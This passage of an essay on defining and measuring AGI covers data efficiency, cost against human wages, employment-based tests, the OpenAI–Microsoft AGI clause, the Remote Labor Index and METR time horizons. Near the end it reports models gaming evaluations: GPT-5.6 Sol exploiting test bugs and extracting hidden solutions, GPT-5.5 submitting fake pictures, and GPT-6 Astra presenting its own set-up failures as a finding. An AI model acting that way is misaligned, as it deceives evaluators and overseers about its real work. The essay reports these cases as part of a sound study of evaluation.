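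Mahoney had a related worry in 2007, when he limited his compression test to a gigabyte of text. Since then, the gap between how much text models train on and how much language a person takes in has grown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much.

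This matters for an assistant because employers keep assigning new tasks. A human assistant can usually learn a new booking system in an afternoon. Patel reports that AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to learn, even one as minor as polishing Word documents. The experts write examples and marking schemes, and the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

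*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most comparisons of how much data humans and models need to learn are unfair, because the human learner already has prior knowledge. It cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like what they were. With the main visual clues hidden, players took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. The essay also counts everything a child sees, hears and touches as training data, and by that measure a child may receive as much as a leading model.

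Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf miss much of this experience and are just as intelligent. He also rejects the idea that evolution did the equivalent of a model's training, because the genome, at 3 GB, is too small to hold a trained network. Page had used the same fact to argue that the brain's algorithm is simple. The two conclusions are compatible, because a short set of instructions can build a brain that then has to learn nearly everything within one lifetime.

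In the comments on the essay, Byrnes proposed a fairer comparison, in which a learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then get 30 hours in a real car. He wrote that no existing program could learn to drive that way, or somebody would already have done it. The essay's author replied that some algorithmic ideas were missing, but also that the resulting system might be too big for a car's computer. This suggests a difficulty for Bach, because the author expects that learning from less data will mostly take more computing. A system might therefore meet the part of Bach's demand about data by violating the part about computing.

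A bigger model alone wouldn't solve the problem. Using published formulas for how models improve with size, Patel calculates that even an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth as much data to do equally well.

Bach's complaint about computing applies better to training than to answering questions. If Kimi K3 produces 1,000 tokens, mostly reasoning, to answer a simple query, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. A brain would perform that many in a fifth of a second, at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

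*Hostages* (2026) compares the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts that a large network consumes over months of training. By the age of 18, a brain has used about 3.2 megawatt-hours. A training run that drew ten megawatts for three months would use nearly 22,000, about 7,000 times as much. But developers can copy the trained model, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. If a million people use the model, its training has taken far less energy per user than a brain uses in 18 years.

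Taken literally, Bach's standard would also exclude people, because it requires having read far less than people have. It describes an exceptionally good learner, which is a reasonable research goal but too strict a minimum for general intelligence.

The ability to learn is part of intelligence, but an examiner can test it without limiting what the machine has already read. The examiner could give the machine an unfamiliar booking system, the manual and one afternoon to learn it. A machine that succeeds has the ability an employer needs, however much it read beforehand. Pei Wang goes further and includes working with limited knowledge and resources in the definition of intelligence.

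### Cheaper than the person it replaces

In the message of April 2008, Mahoney wrote that AGI was meant "to do the work that humans are now paid to do". In his view, the machine had to cost less than human labour but did not have to duplicate the brain. He put the cost of that labour at $10,000 a year worldwide, growing by 3 to 4 per cent annually.

A price limit has advantages over other limits. It combines chips, memory and electricity into one figure, so nobody has to decide how much of each to allow. It also rules out stunts such as spending $10,000 on computing to answer one email. Employers already compare costs this way, and no machine will take over much paid work while people do it for less.

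Mahoney's own figure of $10,000 was too low, however, because it was output per person, not per worker. Six months earlier he had valued all human labour at $66 trillion a year, which is $10,000 for each of the roughly 6.6 billion people alive in 2007, including children and pensioners. The average worker produced considerably more.

He expected computing costs to halve every 1.5 to 2 years. If his estimate for language was right and the trend continued, AGI was at least 10 to 15 years away (2018 to 2023). If there was no shortcut to simulating a brain, it was 30 years away (2038). The dates are consistent, because the brain estimate of 10¹⁶ is a thousand times the language estimate of 10¹³, and a thousandfold fall in price takes about ten halvings, or 15 to 20 years.

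The hardware for the earlier date arrived roughly on time. Carlsmith says an Nvidia V100 chip cost about $10,000 in 2020 and ran 10¹⁴ operations a second, ten times what Mahoney thought language needed. Memory was the tighter limit. Storing 10¹² bits took four of the 32 GB versions, which cost $40,000, or $8,000 a year over five years. Storing 10¹⁵ bits for a whole brain would have taken about 4,000 chips, at nearly $8 million a year. So by 2020 the chips for Mahoney's language estimate cost less than his figure for labour, but no program could yet use them to do an assistant's job.

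Cheap hardware alone doesn't meet the price condition. In AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace imagined a $1,000 "brain" that works 40 hours a week for a few years. It would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that. Once hardware is that cheap, meeting the condition depends almost entirely on whether the software can do the work.

In the expenses example, writing 60,000 tokens costs 90 cents at Moonshot's price of $15 per million. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens the model reads, or 30 cents per million for text it has recently processed. If the model also reads 400,000 tokens, nine-tenths of them at the lower rate, that adds 23 cents, for a total of $1.13. Half an hour of human work costs $2.50 at $5 an hour, which is Mahoney's annual figure divided by 2,000 hours, or $10 at $20 an hour. The other two machines below are imaginary,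 but they run the same program and produce the same spreadsheet.

| Machine | Time | Cost | As fast as the assistant? | Cheaper at $5 an hour? | Cheaper at $20 an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 16 minutes | $1.13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow and cheap | 161 minutes | $0.40 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fast and expensive | 2 minutes | $6.00 | Yes | No | Yes |

If the definition compared a machine's cost with local wages, an expensive machine would count as AGI in a high-wage country and stop counting when moved to a poorer one. Comparing cost with wages is a sensible way to decide where to sell a machine, but it can't measure the machine's intelligence.

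Mistakes change the calculation too. Suppose somebody on the assistant's wage spends five minutes checking each spreadsheet, always notices errors, and has the machine start again when it finds one. If each attempt costs *c*, each check costs *v*, and the machine succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a correct spreadsheet is

$$\frac{c+v}{p}.$$

At $20 an hour, the check costs $1.67. Moonshot's service then costs $3.50 per correct spreadsheet if its success rate is 80 per cent, and $7 if the rate is only 40 per cent, which is still less than the human's $10. A machine that fails more often than it succeeds could therefore pass the price test, so Mahoney's requirement of human accuracy has to remain separate.

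Published costs are rarely complete enough to compare AI with human workers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports average costs per task on a set of economically useful tests: 95 cents for Kimi K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It gives no price for a person doing the same tasks. Kimi K3 would be cheaper than a person paid $20 an hour if the person took more than just under three minutes per task on average, and Claude Fable 5 would be cheaper if the person took more than about eight.

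On some tasks, people would clearly cost more than an AI. Moonshot reports that its model took about two hours to finish a computational astrophysics job that would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. If the model wrote continuously at 62 tokens a second, its output cost less than $7, not including the cost of processing the text it read. The company chose this example, so it is weak evidence about the average job.

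These prices may also leave out part of the cost of training. If a model cost $1 billion to train, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each task if the model does ten billion tasks, and $100,000 if it does only ten thousand. Patel makes the same point about inefficient learning. It would make no sense to educate a person who had to read all the public code in the world before writing any, but a model can spread that effort over billions of sessions. So a very capable model could fail Mahoney's price condition because it has few customers.

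### Leaving hardware out

Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can accomplish, regardless of how it does so. They also think it is enough for a system to demonstrate the required tasks, even if legal or social obstacles prevent its use. They don't discuss price, but by the same reasoning, a machine that does the work in a test has the ability even if nobody can afford to use it.

Leaving hardware scale out of the definition fits Mahoney's imagined job, since the employer sees only the finished work. It also keeps the definition stable. A limit of 10¹⁶ operations a second would have seemed generous in 2008, but a data centre now exceeds it many times over.

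With unlimited hardware, a machine could pass by storing a reply to every possible request, without being able to handle anything new. Mahoney's figures for matching text suggest that this isn't a practical danger, since even whole sentences would need 10⁴³ bytes. No computer is big enough to store every reply, so a machine that passes a broad test with fresh questions has to generalise.

Some programs would succeed only on a computer that nobody can build. Hutter's ideal agent, which searches through all possible programs, is one of them. Requiring a demonstration excludes these programs without setting a specific hardware limit, because a program has to run on a real machine and finish during the test.

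Hardware still matters to the result when the definition leaves it out. The slow machine in the expenses example is as able as the fast one to reconcile accounts, but less able to answer the telephone. An examiner should therefore set time limits only where the work has them, and report the hardware, the time taken and the cost beside the score. An employer can then see whether the office could run the assistant that passed.

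## Paid work as the test, from Nilsson to OpenAI

An assistant's job is one of thousands that people do for pay. In 2005, two years before Mahoney's definition, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed testing machines on all of them. He wanted this "employment test" to replace the Turing test, with progress measured by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. MIRI considered the employment test more demanding than requiring a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earn a university degree.

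In lecture slides, Nilsson listed sample jobs including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. Cleaning and roofing require a body, unlike the work of Mahoney's assistant.

### One teachable system or thousands of programs

Nilsson's fraction counts the jobs that machines can do, however many machines it takes. Separate programs for each job would therefore score as well as one program that did them all. Nilsson argued for building a single general-purpose system rather than a separate program for each job. The system would have a limited set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and people could then teach it to do any job. Turing had similarly proposed in 1950 to build something like a child's mind and educate it.

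The preference has more to do with generality than the test does. Suppose one laboratory covers 60 per cent of jobs with 6,000 programs, and another covers the same jobs with one system that has taken a course in each. Both get the same score on the test. When employers invent a new job, the first laboratory has to write another program, while the second sends its system on another course.

OpenAI left the same gap in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "systems" is plural, so a large enough collection of specialized systems might qualify. "Highly autonomous" excludes tools that a person has to operate, such as spreadsheets and tractors. "Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably", because a machine that only equals people doesn't meet it. But OpenAI didn't specify which humans it meant,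 and a program can be better than the average programmer but much worse than the best.

### Researchers' surveys and Ng's test

Researchers who survey AI experts about the future have used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for two different standards. In their survey of 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They presumably meant a typical member of each profession, since matching a typical human at skilled work such as surgery would be a very low standard.

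Katja Grace and colleagues, who have run a series of surveys since 2016, use "high-level machine intelligence" for the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tell respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, proposed a "Turing-AGI test" at the start of 2026. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, which may be a machine or a skilled professional. The candidate uses a computer with internet access and ordinary software, such as video calling. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, have it take calls, and give it feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person would.

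Ng objected to ordinary benchmarks because developers tune their systems to a fixed set of questions. They can't do this if the judge can choose any job. His test also measures whether the machine learns well from training, an ability Nilsson wanted in the system but left out of the score. A single trial is weak evidence of generality, though, because a machine that learns to take calls may be unable to learn bookkeeping. The test therefore needs many judges who choose very different jobs.

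| Definition | Work included | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Jobs people do for pay, including physical ones | Acceptable performance | Not included |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | Not included |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not included |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task | Better than human workers | Must be cheaper |
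| Ng | Any work a judge sets on a computer | As good as a skilled professional | Not included |

Of these definitions, only the one from Grace and colleagues requires low cost. Mahoney added that condition in a separate message a year after his definition. In OpenAI's definition, "economically valuable" describes the work, so a machine that costs $2,000 to run on a $20 job could still count.

### Four ways to count "most"

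OpenAI didn't specify how to measure "most" work, and the choice can decide whether a machine qualifies. Suppose a town employs 100 people in Nilsson's six sample jobs, all working the same hours, and each job consists of ten tasks. A machine outperforms people as follows:

| Job | Workers | Hourly pay | Tasks the machine does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmer | 20 | $60 | 10 of 10 |
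| Financial examiner | 10 | $50 | 10 of 10 |
| Meeting planner | 5 | $30 | 8 of 10 |
| Receptionist | 15 | $18 | 7 of 10 |
| Housekeeping cleaner | 35 | $16 | 1 of 10 |
| Roofer's helper | 15 | $20 | 0 of 10 |

The machine can do only two of the six jobs completely, or 33 per cent. But it does 36 of the 60 tasks, or 60 per cent. The two complete jobs take up 30 per cent of the town's working hours. Their share of its wages is

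$$\frac{20\times 60+10\times 50}{2{,}980}=\frac{1{,}700}{2{,}980}\approx 57\ \text{per cent.}$$

So the machine does most of the work by tasks or wages, but not by jobs or hours.

The phrase "economically valuable" probably favours measuring work by wages. But wages depend partly on how scarce a skill is, and they leave out unpaid work such as looking after one's own children. If one programmer earned more than three cleaners combined, a machine that replaced the programmer would get more credit than one that replaced all three cleaners.

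Counting tasks is the most lenient method here, because a machine could do seven of a receptionist's ten tasks and the employer may still need a receptionist. Experts also seem to treat tasks and jobs differently. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the forecasts depend heavily on how the questions were worded, or that respondents thought a job involved more than its list of tasks.

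Benchmark makers have to make a similar choice. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to selecting fields by their share of the economy. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. That selection makes sense for a company deciding whether to pay for an expensive model, but a machine could do very well on such a test and still be unable to do most of the work in a country.

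The count also depends on whether it includes physical work. If we leave out the cleaners and roofers, the machine in the example accounts for half the jobs, 88 per cent of the tasks, 60 per cent of the hours and 80 per cent of the wages. Ng's test excludes physical work. OpenAI's charter has no such stated exception, and people pay for cleaning and roofing, so a literal reading would include both.

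### Work that disappears from the list

Even a precise method of counting jobs must specify the date of the job list, because automation changes what people do for pay. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now, largely because of machines that nobody considers intelligent. If an examiner counts only the jobs that people still hold, each job a machine takes over drops off the list, so the machine could take over one occupation after another and never reach half of those left. If the examiner keeps the original list, a machine might pass by doing work that employers stopped needing decades ago.

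Recent tests have this problem on a small scale. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, excludes content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's work, dropped a basic chart-making task after a model began producing acceptable charts most of the time. Both decisions make the tests more useful for tracking progress, but they also lower the tests' estimates of how much paid work AI can do, because they remove some of the work it does best.

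New kinds of work also appear. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in November 2026 with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that clients were asking for new combinations of skills. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) use the electronic calculator to explain why this matters. It replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't learn other jobs as those people did. Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI that could do all current remote work, without having been over-prepared for the test, could probably learn new jobs too. An examiner can check this by including jobs that didn't exist when the developers finished the system.

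### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring Nilsson's fraction, although it covers only work done on a computer. Mazeika and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Most came from freelancers, who sold the researchers a client's brief, the files that came with it and the finished work. The projects include making five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, drawing six furniture layouts for an apartment and building a browser game in which falling objects merge.

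The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few projects were much larger, so the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. The researchers kept 230 of the projects private to stop developers from preparing for them.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design can satisfy every item and still look amateurish. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

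A tie therefore counts as a success. An agent that tied on every project would score 100 per cent but would not meet the requirement in OpenAI's charter to "outperform" humans. The human standard is also demanding, because the researchers kept only projects that the professional had completed successfully, so the professionals automatically score 100 per cent. A second freelancer with the same brief would surely fail sometimes, but the index does not include a figure for how often.

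In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Across all the agents, the evaluators judged 46 per cent of the work to be poor and 36 per cent to be incomplete, including some videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Counting by money gives a different result from counting by projects, as in the imaginary town. The six projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent. Grok 4 completed 2.1 per cent of the projects, worth $858, while GPT-5 completed only 1.7 per cent, but these were worth $1,180.

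The score had risen to 16.1 per cent by the summer of 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported Claude Fable 5's result. Part of the gain probably came from a better harness. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how a second agent acted as a demanding client. This agent opened the files, checked them against the brief and returned them for correction until it approved them or the money ran out.

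Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend up to $50. It attempted 218 projects and succeeded on about 35. If it had spent the full $150 every time, each accepted project would have cost about $930, more than the average professional charged. The automation rate doesn't account for cost, but Mazeika and colleagues separately calculate how much AI lowers the cost of the whole set of projects.

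In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent in Anthropic's own measurements, up from 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1, released two months earlier (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). On a set of 240 projects, that is about 99 projects, compared with six a little over a year before.

Better work is also harder to judge. In 2025 the evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, which was enough because the mistakes were often obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expected judging to take longer as the work improved. AI judges are so far a poor substitute for human evaluators. In the summer tests, the AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, according to 新智元. GPT-5.5 had also submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model.

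### What the scores mean for an assistant

A score of 41.3 per cent is compatible with doing an assistant's job well, even though an assistant whose employer rejected three in every five pieces of work wouldn't last long. The index compares one AI with an animator on the earbuds, an architect on the apartment and a game developer on the game. Hardly any human assistant could do these projects at all, and an ordinary one who attempted all 240 might well score lower than Fable 5.2.

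An agent could also complete every project in the index and still do an assistant's job badly. Upwork has a "Virtual Assistance" category, but the final set contains no projects from it. The researchers excluded work that requires talking to clients, cooperating with a team or waiting to see how something turns out, and they told the agents not to ask questions. Much of an assistant's day consists of these things. The projects also don't require an agent to remember a client's preferences, such as a dislike of early meetings.

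Two of Mahoney's four sample tasks have some equivalent in the index. Music composition makes up about 6 per cent of the projects, and management consulting is one of the categories. But the consulting projects begin with a finished brief, whereas Mahoney's assistant had to find the client first.

Epoch AI's tests are closer to ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the same standards as employees' work. The highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

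One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows that a skilled system can still need supervision. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, whereas a good research assistant would probably have suspected the set-up.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard. Epoch's staff do more specialised work than most assistants, so this doesn't settle whether the models could manage somebody's calendar. But it is good evidence against assuming that a model that can prove theorems or write large programs can also do an office job unsupervised. The models aren't yet accurate enough at Epoch's work to meet Mahoney's requirement, even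 if correcting their drafts saves an employee time.

### The definition in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft

OpenAI's definition became legally important because the company had promised Microsoft rights that depended on it. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that such an agreement needs something more concrete than the charter's wording. Lawyers can't easily establish the day a machine begins to outperform humans at most work.

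In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement of the revised partnership contains neither this figure nor any other definition of AGI, so the threshold rests on The Information's account.

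A profit threshold is easier to apply than the charter, but it measures earnings rather than the ability to do human work. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising, yet its search engine is not considered generally intelligent. A system could also do most human work and earn little because competitors offered the same thing at cost. The reported wording partly covers this case because it requires only the ability to generate the profits. But then somebody has to judge what a system could earn, which makes the test much less precise.

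Microsoft stood to lose rights and income once AGI arrived, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration, but it didn't name the experts or publish the standard they would apply.

Several terms of the agreement depended on the panel or on AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, limits on computing power would apply, set well above what developers were then using to train leading models.

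On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI said this changed nothing in their relationship, and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. So the contract had a definition separate from the charter's, but the companies had not made it public.

Two months later they changed the terms that depended on it. The April column below follows the statement that OpenAI published on 27 April 2026:

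| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Cloud services | Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has exclusive access to OpenAI's programming interface until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

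The new payments are due "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The published terms support them, because every term that had depended on AGI now has a fixed date or no longer exists. In the same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles for the company, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as putting less emphasis on AGI than the 2018 charter had. When OpenAI made its claims about GPT-6 Astra in September, its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether anyone agreed with those claims.

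## Measuring speed and accuracy against human experts

Mahoney's phrase "at least as fast and as accurately" sets two conditions, and a system that does better on one often does worse on the other. Suppose a human assistant answers 50 customer emails in two hours and gets one wrong. An AI model takes five minutes and gets eight wrong when set to reason briefly, but takes three hours and gets none wrong when set to reason at length. The model meets Mahoney's definition only if, at some setting in between, it finishes within two hours and gets at most one wrong.

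Models lose a lot of accuracy when they have to answer immediately. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested them on 43 benchmarks without the written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) that they normally produce first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right about half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the test and found that the equivalent time for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because the model got nearly everything in the test right.

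### Turning two conditions into one

As with the range of tasks, requiring the machine to match the assistant's speed and accuracy on every job is too strict, and comparing averages is too lenient. For example, an assistant might take ten minutes on each of 100 jobs, while the machine takes one minute on 99 of them and 500 minutes on the last. The machine's average is about six minutes, but the employer waits more than eight hours for the last job.

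A third method gives the machine and the assistant the same deadline and compares what each has produced when time runs out. If *M*(*t*) is the quality of the machine's work after time *t*, and *P*(*t*) is the quality of the person's, the machine passes when *M*(*t*) ≥ *P*(*t*). The result can depend on the deadline, because people also do better with more time. These are imaginary marks out of 100 for a briefing on a rival company:

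| Deadline | Assistant | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 | 55 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 65 |
| 1 day | 85 | 70 |

The machine passes at ten minutes and at an hour, and fails at a day.

An examiner can also hold quality constant and compare times. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, did this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) with people who were using AI to speed up a program. People with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The same method could compare a machine with a human assistant, but only on work where the machine eventually matches the assistant's quality.

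### Ngo's t-AGI

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines AGI relative to a time limit. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time *t* per task. AGI is then a matter of degree, and a system can be a one-minute AGI without being a one-day AGI.

In one minute, an expert can look up a fact, answer a question about a short text, give reasons for an opinion or blur part of a photograph. A 1-minute AGI does most such tasks better than most experts. It could handle many of the questions an assistant gets in the corridor, but might not be able to plan a trip.

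In one day, an expert can negotiate a business deal, review a scientific paper or become proficient with unfamiliar software. Most individual tasks an employer gives an assistant can also be done within a day, including some that the assistant has to learn how to do first.

A 1-month AGI would have to supervise large projects, carry out plans such as founding a startup, and become proficient in new fields. Suppose an assistant spends a month organising a conference. In the fourth week the number of guests changes, and the assistant has to remember what the caterer agreed to in the first week. A 1-day AGI might do each errand well and still lose track of the whole project. Ngo thinks staying coherent over a long period is very difficult, even for people. He adds that longer tasks are also difficult for language models because such tasks are further from anything in their training.

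Long deadlines also make the definition hard to test. If ten experts attempt each of 100 tasks, the one-minute test takes about 17 hours of human work. The one-day test takes 1,000 working days, or about four years for one person, and the one-month test takes 83 years.

Ngo limits the experts' time but not the machine's. When a commenter complained about this, he replied that this difference was the whole point. A machine that took a week to beat an expert's one-minute answers would still be a 1-minute AGI, so his definition drops Mahoney's condition on speed. Ngo expects this to matter little, because a machine that can do a task at all will usually need only a negligible share of the world's computing power, but speed would still matter in live tasks such as answering the telephone.

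Another difficulty is that experts have had years to prepare before they are timed. The same commenter pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten could give one-second answers about string theory that were far beyond any AI of the time. After spending a month or two designing a new kind of lidar (a laser-based distance sensor), the commenter could also immediately list the consequences of changing the laser. Ngo replied that the research itself was a one-month task, and that it was unfair to ask only about the subject an expert had just studied. Ngo's objection is reasonable for an exam covering all of human knowledge, but less so for a job, because an assistant who has spent three years in an office is asked mainly about that office.

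### METR's time horizon

METR has turned the comparison with timed experts into a measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. "Length" means how long a skilled person takes, however long the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

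1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth fails, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours.
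3. METR gives the AI a harness and runs it six times on each task.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 per cent.

The curve is a logistic one. For a task of length *t* and a chance of success *p*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give it as

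$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here α reflects the AI's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At *p* = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the curve, with β about 0.56 if *t* is in minutes and α about 4.0:

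| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A model with a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in each group could safely delegate the first group, but would gain nothing by having the model retry the second.

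METR's 2-hour horizon is a much easier standard to meet than Ngo's 2-hour AGI. It only requires an AI to pass an automatic check on half the two-hour tasks in a few technical fields, while Ngo's requires it to beat most experts on most kinds of mental work.

### From 50 minutes to no reliable figure

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes, and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up, and METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days (95 per cent interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The table mixes results from METR's original tasks and the larger set it adopted in January 2026, so small differences between entries mean little.

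| Model | Date | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record. Claude Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks of the new year.

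The measurements became less reliable as the time horizons grew. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was already wide, at 75 to 350 minutes. The January 2026 task set has 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR (2026) had human times for only five of them. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that it exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. A human assistant who copied the answers would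 also be fast and accurate, so a test of speed and accuracy needs rules about how the work is done.

By November 2026, METR was relying on a wider range of evidence. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented an updated chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate evaluation that month, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2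 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### Why an assistant needs more than 50 per cent

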